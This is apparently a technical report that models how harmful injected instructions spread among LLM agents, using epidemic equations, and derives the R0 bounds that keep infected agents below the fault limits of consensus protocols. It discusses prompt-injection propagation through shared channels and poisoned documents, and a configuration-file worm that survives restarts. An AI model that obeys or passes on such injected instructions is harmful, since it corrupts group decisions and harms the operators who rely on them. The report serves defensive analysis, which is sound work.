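This equation follows from an agent's chance of escaping infection. Over the whole outbreak, infected agents make an average of R0 × z attempts to infect each member of the group. If the attempts fall at random, the chance that a given agent receives none and stays uninfected is exp(−R0·z). The equation has no simple algebraic solution, but trial and error gives z ≈ 0.80 when R0 is 2. About 80 per cent of the group is therefore infected at some point, although no more than about 15 per cent is infected at once.

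| R0 | Endemic share (SIS) | Peak share (SIR) | Share ever infected (SIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.4% | 18% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 48% | 99% |

Patching lowers the peak infected share proportionally most when R0 is a little above one. It cuts the peak from 9 per cent to 0.4 per cent at an R0 of 1.1, but only from 80 to 48 per cent at an R0 of 5, because a fast infection reaches most agents before the operator has patched many of them.

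### From plague to computer viruses

The SIR equations come from *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (Kermack and McKendrick, 1927). The paper showed that an epidemic wanes once the susceptible population has fallen to a threshold density, below which an infected person is more likely to recover or die than to infect somebody else. An epidemic can therefore end while some people are still susceptible, and without the germ weakening. Some of Kermack and McKendrick's contemporaries thought that an epidemic ended only when nobody was left to infect, and others believed that the germ weakened during the epidemic. Similarly, the number of infected agents can fall even if the harmful instruction is as effective as before.

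They also found that when a population starts just above the threshold, an epidemic reduces the number of susceptible members to about as far below the threshold as it started above. With an R0 of 1.1, a group of 1,000 agents has a threshold of 909 susceptible agents and starts 91 above it. The rule gives about 182 infections, and the final-size equation gives 176. A slight increase in infectivity can therefore cause a marked epidemic in a population that was previously safe. For agents, a new tool or a busier shared channel could have the same effect.

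They also showed that when a disease such as malaria passes between people through an intermediate host, its spread depends on the product of the two population densities, and neither population has a threshold of its own. Agents that infect one another through shared documents are similar. If an infected agent contaminates three documents before its reset, and each document infects half an agent on average before somebody deletes it, one infected agent leads to 1.5 others. Deleting the documents twice as fast would reduce this to 0.75, even if the operator reset the agents no faster.

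Anderson and May brought the model back to prominence in 1979 after decades of neglect, according to MathWorld's *Kermack-McKendrick Model*. In the early 1990s, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied epidemic theory to computer viruses, and *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) summarises this work. The "birth rate" is the daily chance that an infected machine passes the virus on, and the "death rate" is the daily chance that somebody finds and cleans the machine. A cleaned machine can be infected again, so the model is SIS. In one simulation of 100 machines with a birth rate five times the death rate, the number infected rose and then levelled off. The endemic-share formula gives a plateau of about 80 machines.

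Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij (2009), in *Virus Spread in Networks*, restate Kephart and White's model for a network in which every machine has the same number of neighbours. The transmission rate is the infection rate per connection multiplied by each machine's number of neighbours. They point out that the equation is the logistic model of population growth, which Verhulst introduced in 1838.

Kephart and White compared their theory with IBM's records of virus incidents, which by 1995 covered six years and several hundred thousand PCs. Thousands of viruses existed, but fewer than 10 per cent had ever appeared in a real incident. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses being below the epidemic threshold. The viruses that did spread grew more slowly than the simple equations predict, which the paper explains by noting that people exchanged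 software mostly with a few others nearby. It also suggests that well-protected businesses had so few infected machines because people who found one checked its neighbours too, which raised the recovery rate where the virus was spreading.

A case that White and colleagues describe shows the difference between cleaning machines and changing R0. In early 1992, news reports warned that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on 6 March, and many people checked their computers. They found and removed many viruses of all kinds. Incidents fell for a few months, then rose again. In an SIS model, a single round of cleaning should have this effect because it lowers the infected share without changing β or γ. Similarly, if an operator resets a group of agents once but misses one carrier, the infection can return to the same endemic share.

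The Brain virus, by contrast, became much rarer because most PCs came to start from hard disks, which it could not infect. It had spread when people started their PCs from infected diskettes, so the change permanently reduced its birth rate.

### Why models of agents are usually SIS

Most published models of infection among agents have the SIS form, because a reset clears an agent's working memory but does not change its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The agent is therefore as likely to obey the same message if it arrives again as it was the first time.

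In Gu and colleagues' model, half of the agents in each round ask questions and the other half answer, and only a questioner can infect its partner. The share of agents carrying the harmful image, c, changes at the rate

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

Here β is the chance that a carrier infects a clean partner in one chat. It is divided by two because an agent asks the questions in only half of its chats. In this report's terms, the transmission rate is β/2 and R0 is β/(2γ). The infection dies out if β is at most 2γ. Otherwise, the fraction of agents that are carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. If infection always succeeds (β = 1) and a carrier has a one in four chance of recovering in each round (γ = 1/4), R0 is 2 and half of the agents remain carriers.

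An agent in this model recovers by forgetting. It keeps a fixed number of recent images, and the harmful one disappears when newer ones push it out. The agent can accept it again in a later chat. An agent carrying the image misbehaves only with some probability in each round, so the share of agents misbehaving at a given moment is the share of carriers times that probability. The other carriers can still infect their partners.

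Wu and colleagues use the vocabulary of SIR, with agents that are susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. An exposed agent has received the harmful material but not yet acted on it. However, they state that recovery gives no lasting immunity and that a reset agent can become susceptible again. In the long run, such a group behaves more like SIS. At an R0 of 2, an operator who used the SIR peak would expect 15 per cent of the agents to be infected, when the true figure could be 50 per cent. The expectation that an outbreak will end on its own also depends on immunity, because in SIS recovered agents become susceptible again.

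Temporary patches give a result between those of the two models. Suppose the operator blocks the wording of a harmful instruction, and the attacker takes 20 hours on average to find a wording that gets past the block. With an R0 of 2, the infection holds steady when half of the agents are susceptible, because each infected agent then causes one new infection. The other half are infected or temporarily protected. An agent spends four hours infected for every 20 hours protected, so one sixth of that half, or about 8 per cent of the group, is infected. The first wave would still peak at 15 per cent or more, because hardly any agents are protected when it arrives.

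New agents can also keep an infection going. Kermack and McKendrick's 1932 sequel, reprinted as *Contributions to the mathematical theory of epidemics* (1991), extended their theory to populations that gain new members through birth or immigration. An operator who patches every infected agent but keeps starting new ones from the old configuration is also adding susceptible members to the population.

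### Conditions for using the equations

The formulas for the endemic share, the peak and the final size rest on several simplifications:

- The group is large enough for chance to average out. Van Mieghem and colleagues show that an SIS infection in any finite group must eventually die out, although above the threshold this may take so long that it never happens in practice.
- Every agent is equally susceptible and equally likely to contact every other agent.
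- The rates stay constant, so the operator does not speed up resets during the outbreak and the attacker does not improve the instruction.
- After the first infection, no more arrive from outside the group.

In Kermack and McKendrick's general theory, a member's infectiousness and chance of recovery can vary with the time since infection. The final-size equation still holds if R0 is defined as the number of infections a member would cause over its whole illness in a fully susceptible population. The formula for the peak does not carry over in the same way.

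Kermack and McKendrick tested their constant-rate equations on weekly plague deaths in Bombay between December 1905 and July 1906. They assumed, among other things, that all rats were equally susceptible and equally likely to be infected, and conceded that "none of these assumptions are strictly fulfilled". The calculated curve still roughly followed the deaths, but they warned readers not to infer the actual values of the rates from the fit. Likewise, an outbreak among agents that follows one of these curves would not prove that the agents mix evenly or that their infection and recovery rates are constant.

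## When the infected share stays below the fault limit

A consensus protocol tolerates faulty agents up to a share φ of the group, and an epidemic model predicts what share will be infected. Setting the two shares equal gives the largest R0 at which the protocol's assumption still holds. The values below are calculated from the standard equations, not experimental results. They describe a large group in which all agents mix evenly, the rates stay constant, one infected agent starts the outbreak, and every infected agent counts as faulty.

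### The largest R0 that a protocol can tolerate

If the operator resets infected agents but does not patch them (SIS), the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R0. This is below φ when

R0 < 1/(1 − φ).

R0 must therefore be below 1.5 for a protocol that tolerates one third, and below 2 for one that tolerates one half.

If the operator also patches the agents (SIR), the infected share rises to a peak of 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0 and then falls. There is no simple formula for the R0 at which this peak equals φ, but trial and error gives about 3.28 for φ = 1/3 and 5.36 for φ = 1/2.

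Patching helps much less if the limit covers every agent infected at any point in the run, as it must when infected agents can leak shares of a key. The final-size equation, z = 1 − exp(−R0·z), must then give a z below φ. Substituting φ for z and solving for R0 gives

R0 < −ln(1 − φ)/φ,

or about 1.22 for one third and 1.39 for one half. Without patching, this stricter kind of limit requires an R0 below 1, since almost every agent eventually catches an infection that persists.

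If nobody cleans the agents (SI), no bound holds for ever. The infection passes any limit eventually, and the only question is when.

| Model, and what the limit counts | φ = 1/2 | φ = 1/3 | φ = 1/4 | φ = 1/5 | φ = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS, infected at the same time | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| SIS, ever infected | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SIR, infected at the same time | 5.36 | 3.28 | 2.62 | 2.28 | 2.08 |
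| SIR, ever infected | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| SI | none | none | none | none | none |

The shares of one quarter, one fifth and one sixth come from models in which faults move to new members in every round. Infections that last longer lower the limit less, and the new limit can be calculated from the formula of Bonomi and colleagues, n > 3a + 2s + b. Suppose a share i of the group is infected and a fraction γ of the infected agents recovers in each round, so that agents cleaned in the last round make up γi of the group. The group can then tolerate an infected share of up to 1/(3 + γ) if cleaned agents stay silent for a round, 1/(3 + 2γ) if they unknowingly send everybody the same wrong value, and 1/(3 + 3γ) if they send whatever the attacker prepared. With a γ of one quarter, these limits are 31, 29 and 27 per cent, and the largest admissible R0 is 1.44, 1.40 and 1.36. Faster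 recovery lowers the admissible R0 a little, but it lowers the actual R0 by more, so it is still worthwhile.

Agents that malfunction without being infected also count toward the fault limit. If a share m of the agents can't follow the protocol, and they catch and pass on the infection as readily as the others, the bound for SIS becomes R0 < (1 − m)/(1 − φ). If a tenth of the agents malfunction, a protocol that tolerates faults in one third of agents needs an R0 below 1.35.

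### Using the bounds

The SIS rows apply to most groups of agents, since a reset agent is usually as vulnerable as before. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) offers weak support for this from a different kind of contagion. It simulated an evacuation shelter in which alarm spread from one agent to others, and fitted both models to the alarmed share. SIR fit worse, but neither model could reproduce both phases of the spread with a single pair of rates. If the same is true of harmful instructions, the infection may spread faster than the bound allows during one phase even when the average R0 is within it.

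When R0 is close to 1.5, a modest error in estimating it can mean that the endemic share is above one third instead of below it. The share is 29 per cent at an R0 of 1.4 and 38 per cent at 1.6. Aiming for an R0 of 1.2 would leave room for such errors, because the endemic share would be 17 per cent.

Wu and colleagues calculate R0 as the number of handoffs an infected agent makes before recovery times the chance that each recipient adopts the instruction. If that chance is 25 per cent, an infected agent must make fewer than six handoffs before its reset to keep R0 below the bound of 1.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides R0 into five factors: the contact rate, how long an infected agent stays active, and the chances that a message arrives, works on its reader and leaves a lasting change. Because the factors multiply, moderate improvements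 in two of them can be enough to bring R0 below the bound. If R0 is 4, cutting contacts by 30 per cent and halving the active time reduces it to 1.4.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out that a tenfold drop in the chance that each attempt succeeds achieves nothing if each infected agent reaches ten times as many others. A team that adds agents to a shared channel can therefore lose the margin it gained by switching to a more resistant model.

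The bounds apply only if R0 counts new infections over the whole period of infection. *AgentWorm* labels some of its curves "R0" when they show new infections in a single cycle of interaction. For the most resistant of its five models, this number is 2. The paper assumes that only 5 per cent of infected agents recover in each cycle, and its ratio of transmission to recovery for that model is about 21. That ratio is the number to compare with the table, and the endemic share is about 95 per cent. Reading the 2 as R0 would make the infection look just about tolerable for a protocol with a limit of one half.

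### Whether recovery must outpace transmission

A fixed fault limit may hold even when agents infect one another faster than they recover, which means an R0 above 1. Ostrovsky and Yung assumed something similar to an R0 below 1 when they let detection keep pace with infection. The rule that Gu and colleagues propose for a provable defence sets the same condition for agents that chat in pairs, by requiring the chance of infection in a chat to be at most twice the chance of recovery in a round.

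A consensus protocol only requires the infected share to stay below φ, whereas this condition makes a small outbreak shrink until it disappears. For agents that chat in pairs, the infected share stays below one third if the chance of infection is less than three times the chance of recovery, and below one half if it is less than four times. For example, if the chance of infection is 25 per cent and the chance of recovery is 10 per cent, the infection never dies out but settles at 20 per cent of the group, so a protocol that tolerates one third of agents being faulty can keep working.

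*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) overlooks this range when it states that once the chance of infection exceeds twice the chance of recovery, the infected share rises steadily and the system heads for widespread compromise. With constant rates, the share rises only as far as the endemic level, which may be low. The claim that the share stays under a fault limit "only if recovery outpaces transmission" is therefore false. Recovery does have to outpace transmission to eliminate the infection, or to stay under a limit that counts every agent ever infected when nobody patches the agents.

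An R0 between 1 and 1.5 keeps the infected share below the fault limit only if infected agents waste some of their attempts on agents that are already infected. The usual threshold of 1 ignores this waste because, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes, it assumes that the number of susceptible agents has hardly fallen. If infected agents could recognise one another and contact only clean agents, the infection would spread whenever R0 exceeded 1, until few clean agents were left. A designer who can't rule out such targeting should treat 1 as the bound on R0.

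An R0 below 1 is also not enough to keep the infected share below the limit, since the first wave may exceed it. Suppose the same poisoned document infects half of 1,000 agents at once, and resets end each infection after four hours on average. The infected share then takes about 2.3 hours to fall below one third if R0 is 0.5, and about 3.5 hours if R0 is 0.9. Even if the agents couldn't infect one another, it would take 1.6 hours. The protocol's guarantees don't hold during that period, and a contradictory decision made then remains after the agents recover.

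In the SIS model, the infected share never rises above its starting level or the endemic share, whichever is larger. Both must therefore be below the fault limit φ. Lowering R0 reduces the endemic share but not the starting level, which depends on how many agents read the same outside material.

### Cutting contacts as the infection grows

The bounds in the table assume that agents keep talking at the same rate during an outbreak. *Resilient Consensus for Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Spreading Processes* (Wang, Ishii and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when that rate changes. In its model, agents average one another's numbers while an SIR infection spreads, and an infected agent sends everybody the same arbitrary value. Each healthy agent discards the highest and lowest values it receives and averages the rest. An agent that has just recovered counts as infected for one more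 round, because it may still hold a corrupted number.

If every agent can reach every other, this method works as long as fewer than half of the agents are infected at any time. A "policy maker" estimates the infected share, i, and announces how much the agents should reduce their contacts. The adaptive rule keeps at most a fraction 1 − 2i of contacts, a limit that would fall to zero only if half of the agents were infected. Wang and colleagues prove that the infected share stays below (1 − 1/R0)/2, which is less than half, so agreement is possible however large R0 is.

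In one of their examples, R0 is 4. The infected share peaks at about 40 per cent without any reduction and below 25 per cent under the adaptive rule. They also simulated R0 values from 1 to 19, starting with a tenth of the agents infected. The adaptive rule kept the peak under one half throughout, as did a constant reduction calculated separately for each R0. Halving contacts did not when R0 was large, probably because it only halves R0, and according to the table a group with a fault limit of one half needs an R0 below about 5.36.

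The same idea can be adapted to SIS and a limit of one third by letting contacts fall to 1 − 3i of their normal level, where i is the infected share. With an R0 of 5, the infected share would then settle at about 24 per cent instead of 80 per cent. The agents would keep only about a quarter of their usual contacts, which could make them much less useful.

This approach depends heavily on detecting infected agents. If the operator notices only half of them, and so reduces contacts by half as much as the rule requires, the infected share settles at about 43 per cent and the group exceeds its limit. Wang and colleagues also treat ignoring an agent's value as equivalent to avoiding contact with it. This is reasonable when agents exchange numbers, but a language model has already read a message by the time it discards it, so the reduction has to apply to what the model reads.

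### How long the infection takes to reach the limit

When R0 is above the bound, or when nobody cleans the agents, a run is safe only if it ends before the infection reaches the limit. The SI model gives the time this takes. The ratio of infected to clean agents starts at 1 to N − 1 in a group of N and is multiplied by e^β in each unit of time. At the limit, the ratio is φ to 1 − φ. The time to reach it is therefore

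T = (1/β) × ln[(N − 1) × φ/(1 − φ)].

For a limit of one third, φ/(1 − φ) is one half, so T is (1/β) × ln[(N − 1)/2]. In the pairwise chats that Gu and colleagues modelled, the transmission rate β is one half per round if every attempt succeeds. An infection that starts with one agent then reaches a third of 256 agents after 2 × ln(127.5), or about 10 rounds, and a third of a million agents after about 26.

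The time grows with the logarithm of N because the number of infected agents multiplies by a roughly constant factor each round while most agents are clean. Making the group ten times as large adds about 4.6 rounds, whether it grows from 100 to 1,000 agents or from 100,000 to a million. The success rate matters more, because halving it doubles the time for a group of any size.

The formula slightly overstates how fast infection spreads in these chats, because it lets an agent infected in the middle of a round start infecting others immediately. Calculating round by round gives about 12 rounds for 256 agents and 32 for a million. In one of Gu and colleagues' simulations with 256 agents, 14 per cent were misbehaving in round 8 and 91 per cent in round 16, so the infected share passed one third between those rounds. Their simulation of a million agents started with 1,024 carriers instead of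 one, so it does not test the 32-round figure.

Recovery slows the infection. If the endemic share is i* and lies above φ, the SIS equation gives

T = [1/(β − γ)] × ln[(N × i* − 1) × φ/(i* − φ)].

If one carrier in four recovers in each round, R0 is 2, and the times roughly double. They lengthen further as R0 approaches 1.5, and below 1.5 the infected share never reaches one third.

| Agents | Rounds to reach one third, no recovery | Rounds to reach one third, R0 of 2 | Rounds for worst-case exact agreement |
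|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 10 | 22 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 28 | 334 |
| 1,000,000 | 26 | 55 | 333,334 |

The last column uses a result that Anand and Pappas recall, that exact agreement with f faulty members takes at least f + 1 rounds in the worst case. The number of rounds grows in proportion to the size of the group, while the time an infection takes to reach the fault limit grows only with the logarithm of that size, so a larger group is further from finishing before the limit is reached. With 100 agents, a worst-case guarantee needs 34 rounds. An infection without recovery would take longer than that to reach the limit only if each attempt succeeded less than about 23 per cent of the time. With 1,000 agents, the success rate would have to be below about 4 per cent.

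Infection spreads much faster through a shared channel than through pairwise chat. The most resistant model in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* obeyed an injected instruction in 10.7 per cent of attempts. If 256 such agents read every post, and each infected post independently has that chance of infecting each reader, one infected agent infects about 27 others in the first round. In the second round, every clean agent reads 28 infected posts and has about a 4 per cent chance of resisting them all, so the group passes the fault limit. A group of 1,000 also passes it in the second round. Agents running the same model would probably resist or obey the same text together, so the real chance of resisting all 28 posts is likely to be higher.

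### Short decisions and standing services

Language-model agents can reach ordinary decisions in far fewer rounds than the worst case requires. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, had three models exchange answers and reasoning until they agreed. On average, school mathematics took 2.0 rounds, multiple-choice questions on many subjects took 2.3, and competition mathematics took 4.1. The slowest model needed about 15, 45 and 371 seconds per round, respectively, so a group that waits for every model would take about half a minute, under two minutes and 25 minutes.

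If an infection spreads through pairwise chat, a decision that takes two to four rounds finishes within the 10 rounds the infection is calculated to need among 256 agents. It might not finish in time if the agents discuss the question in a shared channel, where the infection needs only two rounds. Ruan and colleagues' agents all read one another's reasoning, and their method assumes that a failed agent stops responding and never lies. Their protocol does reduce exposure to infection by ending the discussion as soon as enough agents have agreed and cancelling the answers still in progress. They report that this made decisions 1.2 to 20 times faster than existing methods.

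The format of the messages can matter more than the number of rounds. Anand and Pappas ran agreement games long enough for an infection to reach the whole group, but the agents exchanged only small integers, which cannot carry an instruction. If ordinary code checks that each vote has the right format before any model reads it, infection can spread only through the discussion around the voting.

A short decision is safe only if few or no agents were infected when it began. When a standing team makes one decision after another, infections carry over from each to the next, so the time that matters runs from the first infection, not from the start of the current decision. If 1,000 agents chat in pairs, take three rounds over each decision and never recover from infection, they can make about four decisions before a third of them are infected. Such a system is not exhaustion-safe in the sense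 of Sousa and colleagues, even though each decision may be short enough to be safe on its own.

An operator could turn a standing service into a series of short runs by restarting all the agents together. If 256 agents chat in pairs, every attempt at infection succeeds and the operator restarts the group every eight rounds, one carrier introduced just after a restart leads to about 18 per cent of the group being infected by the next restart. The group stays under its fault limit without any need to detect infected agents, but it is unavailable while it restarts.

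Restarting the agents in turn avoids that interruption but is much less effective. If each agent restarts every eight rounds at a different time, an infected agent spreads the infection for four rounds on average at the start of an outbreak, so R0 is 2. As the infection grows, agents catch it sooner after a restart and keep it for longer, and the infected share settles at about 64 per cent. For the same reason, R0 must be below about 1.31, instead of 1.5, for a staggered schedule to keep the share under one third.

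Both kinds of restart help only if they remove the infection. In *AgentWorm*, the harmful instruction sat in a configuration file that each agent reloaded at every start, and it was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials. Such an infection follows the SI model unless restarting the agents also replaces the file.

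## Small groups, repeated attacks and uneven contact

The R0 limit of 1.5 applies to the average course of one outbreak in a large group whose members all talk to one another equally. But many teams of agents are small, attackers usually try more than once, and some agents read far more messages than others. Any of these can push a group past its fault limit even when the usual estimate of R0 is well below 1.5.

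### Chance in small groups

A group of ten agents tolerates three faults, so an infection that reaches four agents breaks the protocol's assumption. In a group this small, that can happen by chance.

A birth-death process can model this. The number of infected agents rises by one with each new infection and falls by one with each recovery, at random times. Suppose i of the n agents are infected. Recoveries then happen at the rate γi. Each infected agent makes β attempts per hour, and n − i of the n − 1 other agents are clean, so new infections happen at the rate βi(n − i)/(n − 1). The next event is therefore r_i times as likely to be a recovery as an infection, where

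r_i = (n − 1)/(R0(n − i)).

Let h(i) be the chance that the number of infected agents reaches f + 1 before it reaches zero, if it now stands at i. At the two ends, h(0) = 0 and h(f + 1) = 1. In between, h(i) is the average of h(i − 1) and h(i + 1), weighted by how likely each is to come next, which makes the step from h(i) to h(i + 1) exactly r_i times as large as the step before it. The first step is h(1), and all the steps together must add up to 1. One infected agent therefore leads to f + 1 with probability

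h(1) = 1/(1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂…r_f).

Liu and Van Mieghem (2016), in *Die-out Probability in SIS Epidemic Processes on Networks*, give the same formula for an infection that has to reach every member of the network, whereas here it has to reach only f + 1 members.

For ten agents and an R0 of 0.5, r₁ is 2, r₂ is 2.25 and r₃ is about 2.57. The sum is 1 + 2 + 4.5 + 11.6, or about 19, so the chance is about 1/19, or 5 per cent. For four agents, which tolerate one fault, the formula simplifies to R0/(1 + R0).

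| Agents | Faults tolerated | R0 = 0.5 | R0 = 1 | R0 = 1.5 | R0 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 7 | 2 | 13% | 31% | 45% | 56% |
| 10 | 3 | 5% | 22% | 39% | 51% |
| 100 | 33 | under one in a trillion | 0.07% | 32% | 49% |

At an R0 of 0.5, a single infected agent is extremely unlikely to push a group of 100 past its limit on faulty agents, but in a group of four the chance is one in three. The chance falls below one in a thousand at about 25 agents. In a group of ten, it rises from 5 to 16 per cent if two agents are infected at the start instead of one, for example because both read the same poisoned page.

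With an R0 of 2, group size matters much less, and about half of all outbreaks in a large group die out early. Liu and Van Mieghem approximate the chance of early extinction as 1/R0 for one initial infection, 1/R0² for two, and so on. In their simulations of networks where everyone is connected to everyone else, this approximation became more accurate as the network grew.

Even minor modelling choices affect the results in small groups. *SIS Epidemic Model* (2021) uses 1 − i/n as the fraction of clean agents, which in effect lets an agent contact itself. For four agents and an R0 of 0.5, that choice lowers the result from 33 to 27 per cent.

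The length of infections matters more. The table assumes that an infected agent is equally likely to recover at any moment, so some infections last much longer than others. *Epidemic modelling* (2008) shows that a major outbreak is less likely the more random the infectious period is, and describes this variation as just as important as R0. Resetting each agent a fixed time after its infection removes the variation, which raises the chance of a second infection in the group of four to 1 − exp(−R0). That is 39 per cent instead of 33 at an R0 of 0.5, and 86 instead of 67 at an R0 of 2.

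The same effect explains why the outbreak risk in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* looks so high. For the most resistant model it considers, with 20 readers per message, R0 is 2.14 and the paper gives an 85 per cent chance that one agent starts an outbreak. The approximation 1 − 1/R0 gives only 53 per cent because it allows for agents that recover before reaching anyone, whereas the paper assumes that every infected agent reaches exactly 20 readers.

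### Attackers who try again

The probabilities in the table are for one introduction. If the group of ten faces 20 separate introductions and each has a 5 per cent chance of leading to four infected agents, the chance that at least one does is about 66 per cent.

When attacks are frequent, it is simpler to add them to the SIS equation. Suppose the attacker infects each clean agent directly at the rate ε, for example through web pages that the agents read:

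di/dt = βi(1 − i) + ε(1 − i) − γi.

The infected share now settles at a level above zero whatever R0 is. To keep that level below the tolerated share φ, recoveries must outnumber new infections when i equals φ, so γφ must exceed (βφ + ε)(1 − φ). Dividing by φ gives the condition

γ > (1 − φ)(β + ε/φ).

For a limit of one third, the condition is γ > 2β/3 + 2ε. Without direct attacks, this reduces to the earlier bound, R0 < 1.5. If the agents can't infect one another, it becomes γ > 2ε, so recovery must still be more than twice as fast as direct infection.

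Suppose infections last four hours on average. If R0 is 1, the condition holds when the attacker infects each clean agent less than once every 24 hours on average. At an R0 of 1.2, the limit is once every 40 hours, and at 1.5 the group can't tolerate any direct attacks.

Transmission also amplifies attacks that would be harmless on their own. If the attacker infects each clean agent once every 100 hours, about 4 per cent of the group is infected when R0 is zero, 7 per cent when it is 0.5 and 18 per cent when it is 1.

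Van Mieghem and Cator (2012), in *Epidemics in networks with nodal self-infection and the epidemic threshold*, studied this model because every SIS outbreak in a finite network eventually ends, so strictly speaking no threshold exists. In networks of about 10 or 20 members, the decline is easy to observe at any infection rate. With a small ε added, the network can no longer stay clean permanently. The threshold then becomes the sharp change between a low level of infection, which direct attacks sustain, and a high level, which transmission sustains. Van Mieghem, in *Explosive phase transition in susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemics*, reports that in a network where everybody is connected, this transition exists for any nonzero ε, however small.

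Small groups can exceed the limit even when the condition holds, because the number of infected agents fluctuates around its average. In a group of ten agents with an R0 of 0.5, infections that last four hours, and a direct attack that succeeds on each clean agent once every 100 hours, the average infected share is about 7 per cent. But four or more agents, which is over the limit, are infected about 2 per cent of the time, or half an hour a day, and the group crosses the limit about once every three days. A group of 100 with the same rates would practically never exceed its limit.

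### Uneven contact

Most teams of agents have some members who talk to many others and some who talk to few. To calculate a threshold for such a team, epidemiologists use a contact matrix, a table with a 1 for every pair of agents that exchange messages and a 0 for every other pair. *Transient Dynamics of Epidemic Spreading and Its Mitigation on Large Networks* (2019) states the standard result. An SIS infection dies out if

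(infection rate per link)/γ < 1/λ₁,

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. This number measures how fast the paths open to an infection multiply with each handoff. If every agent has k contacts, λ₁ is k, and the condition is the familiar R0 < 1.

Suppose instead that one coordinator exchanges messages with 99 workers, who never message one another. The average agent has about two contacts, but λ₁ is √99, or about 10. If each infected agent infects an average of 0.2 agents per link before it recovers, an infected coordinator infects about 20 workers, each of which has a fair chance of infecting the coordinator again. Two handoffs multiply the infection by 99 × 0.2², or about 4, which averages to about 2 per handoff. An operator who used the average number of contacts would estimate an R0 of 0.4 and expect the infection to disappear.

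An infection above the epidemic threshold can still stay within the fault limit. Ignoring chance fluctuations, the coordinator in this example would be infected about 71 per cent of the time, but only about 12 per cent of the workers would be infected at once. The infected share passes one third only when each infected agent infects about 0.5 agents per link, five times the value at which the infection starts to persist.

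This distinction matters in scale-free networks, where most members have few links and a few have very many. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* puts the threshold at roughly the inverse of the average number of contacts when members have similar numbers of them. In scale-free networks, the largest hubs gain links as the network grows, so λ₁ rises and the calculated threshold falls towards zero. Agents that read a few very popular message boards or documents might form such a network.

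Physicists disagree about what the vanishing threshold means. *Comment on "Nature of the Epidemic Threshold"* (2013) argues that an infection may survive only around the hubs, without reaching a fixed fraction of the network, and that the true threshold can be above zero when large hubs are rare enough. In Liu and Van Mieghem's simulations of a scale-free network of 1,000 members, almost every infection died out even at twice the calculated threshold. Van Mieghem and Cator describe the formula, 1/λ₁, as a lower bound, so an infection below it should die out, while one above it may or may not persist. A zero threshold is therefore less worrying for a fault limit, which is exceeded only if the infection spreads well beyond the hubs.

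Temporary immunity also helps. *Reemergence of the Epidemic Threshold in SIRS Infections on Connected Stars* (2026) studies networks of linked hubs and finds that a threshold returns if recovered members are immune for a while, probably because an immune hub's neighbours have time to recover before they can infect it again. Similarly, after resetting a coordinator, an operator could block the harmful message there for some hours.

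### Voting as a source of contact

Consensus protocols themselves create contacts. If every agent reads every other agent's message in each round, each reads n − 1 messages, so λ₁ is n − 1.

Suppose each infected message has a 5 per cent chance of infecting its reader, and the operator resets an infected agent after one round. R0 is then 0.45 in a group of ten, 1.5 in a group of 31 and about 5 in a group of 100. A larger group is better protected against bad luck, but in this design it also spreads infection faster. With 100 agents, the chance of infection per message would have to be below about 1.5 per cent to keep R0 under 1.5.

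Signing the votes doesn't change this calculation, since a signature proves who sent a message, not that its text is safe to read. Outside consensus, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* replayed four real financial hoaxes that had reached readers through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a wire-service press release. It concludes that checking the source label would probably have let all four through.

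The designer can instead reduce contact between agents. Routing every message through one coordinator lowers λ₁ from 99 to about 10 in a group of 100, though the coordinator then becomes the agent most likely to be infected. If ordinary code reads and counts the votes, the votes don't contribute to λ₁.

### Groups that mix models

Agents that run on different models may differ in how easily they catch an infection. The next-generation matrix, which Wu and colleagues apply to agents, handles this by recording how many agents of each type one infected agent of each type infects before it recovers. R0 is the largest eigenvalue of that matrix. For two types,

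R0 = ½[a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)],

where a and d are the infections that each type causes among its own kind, and b and c are the infections that each causes in the other.

Suppose half the agents in a large group run a vulnerable model that obeys 40 per cent of harmful handoffs, and half run a resistant model that obeys 5 per cent. Every infected agent makes eight handoffs before its reset. If seven of them go to its own type, then a is 2.8, d is 0.35, b is 0.05 and c is 0.4, so R0 is 2.8. The table compares this with two other ways of arranging the same agents.

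| Handoffs to own type | R0 | Vulnerable agents infected | Resistant agents infected | Whole group infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 1.2 | 25% | 9% | 17% |
| 4 of 8 | 1.8 | 49% | 11% | 30% |
| 7 of 8 | 2.8 | 65% | 5% | 35% |

R0 varies from 1.2 to 2.8 depending on how the agents are arranged. Placing resistant agents between vulnerable ones slows the infection, because most handoffs from a vulnerable agent then fail. An operator would first calculate R0 from the average chance of obeying a handoff, 22.5 per cent, which gives 1.8 for every arrangement.

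The bound of 1.5 is also too strict here. With evenly mixed contacts, R0 is 1.8, and the formula for identical agents predicts that 44 per cent are infected. The actual share is 30 per cent, because the vulnerable half is already heavily infected and the resistant half is hard to infect.

In other groups the bound is too lenient. Suppose a tenth of the agents send messages and infect one another with an R0 of 1.2, while the rest only read. The readers receive the same messages as the senders but run a model that is ten times as likely to obey them. Since readers infect nobody, R0 for the whole group is still 1.2. About 17 per cent of the senders and about two thirds of the readers are infected, or 62 per cent of the group. R0 determines whether the infection persists, but the number of faulty agents also depends on members who catch the infection without passing it on. These members count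 toward the fault limit if they vote.

### Weaknesses that agents share

All of these calculations treat infection attempts as independent, but agents on the same model tend to obey or resist a text together because the same weights process it. Wu and colleagues note that shared prompts and common model versions can also cause the first failures in a group to cluster.

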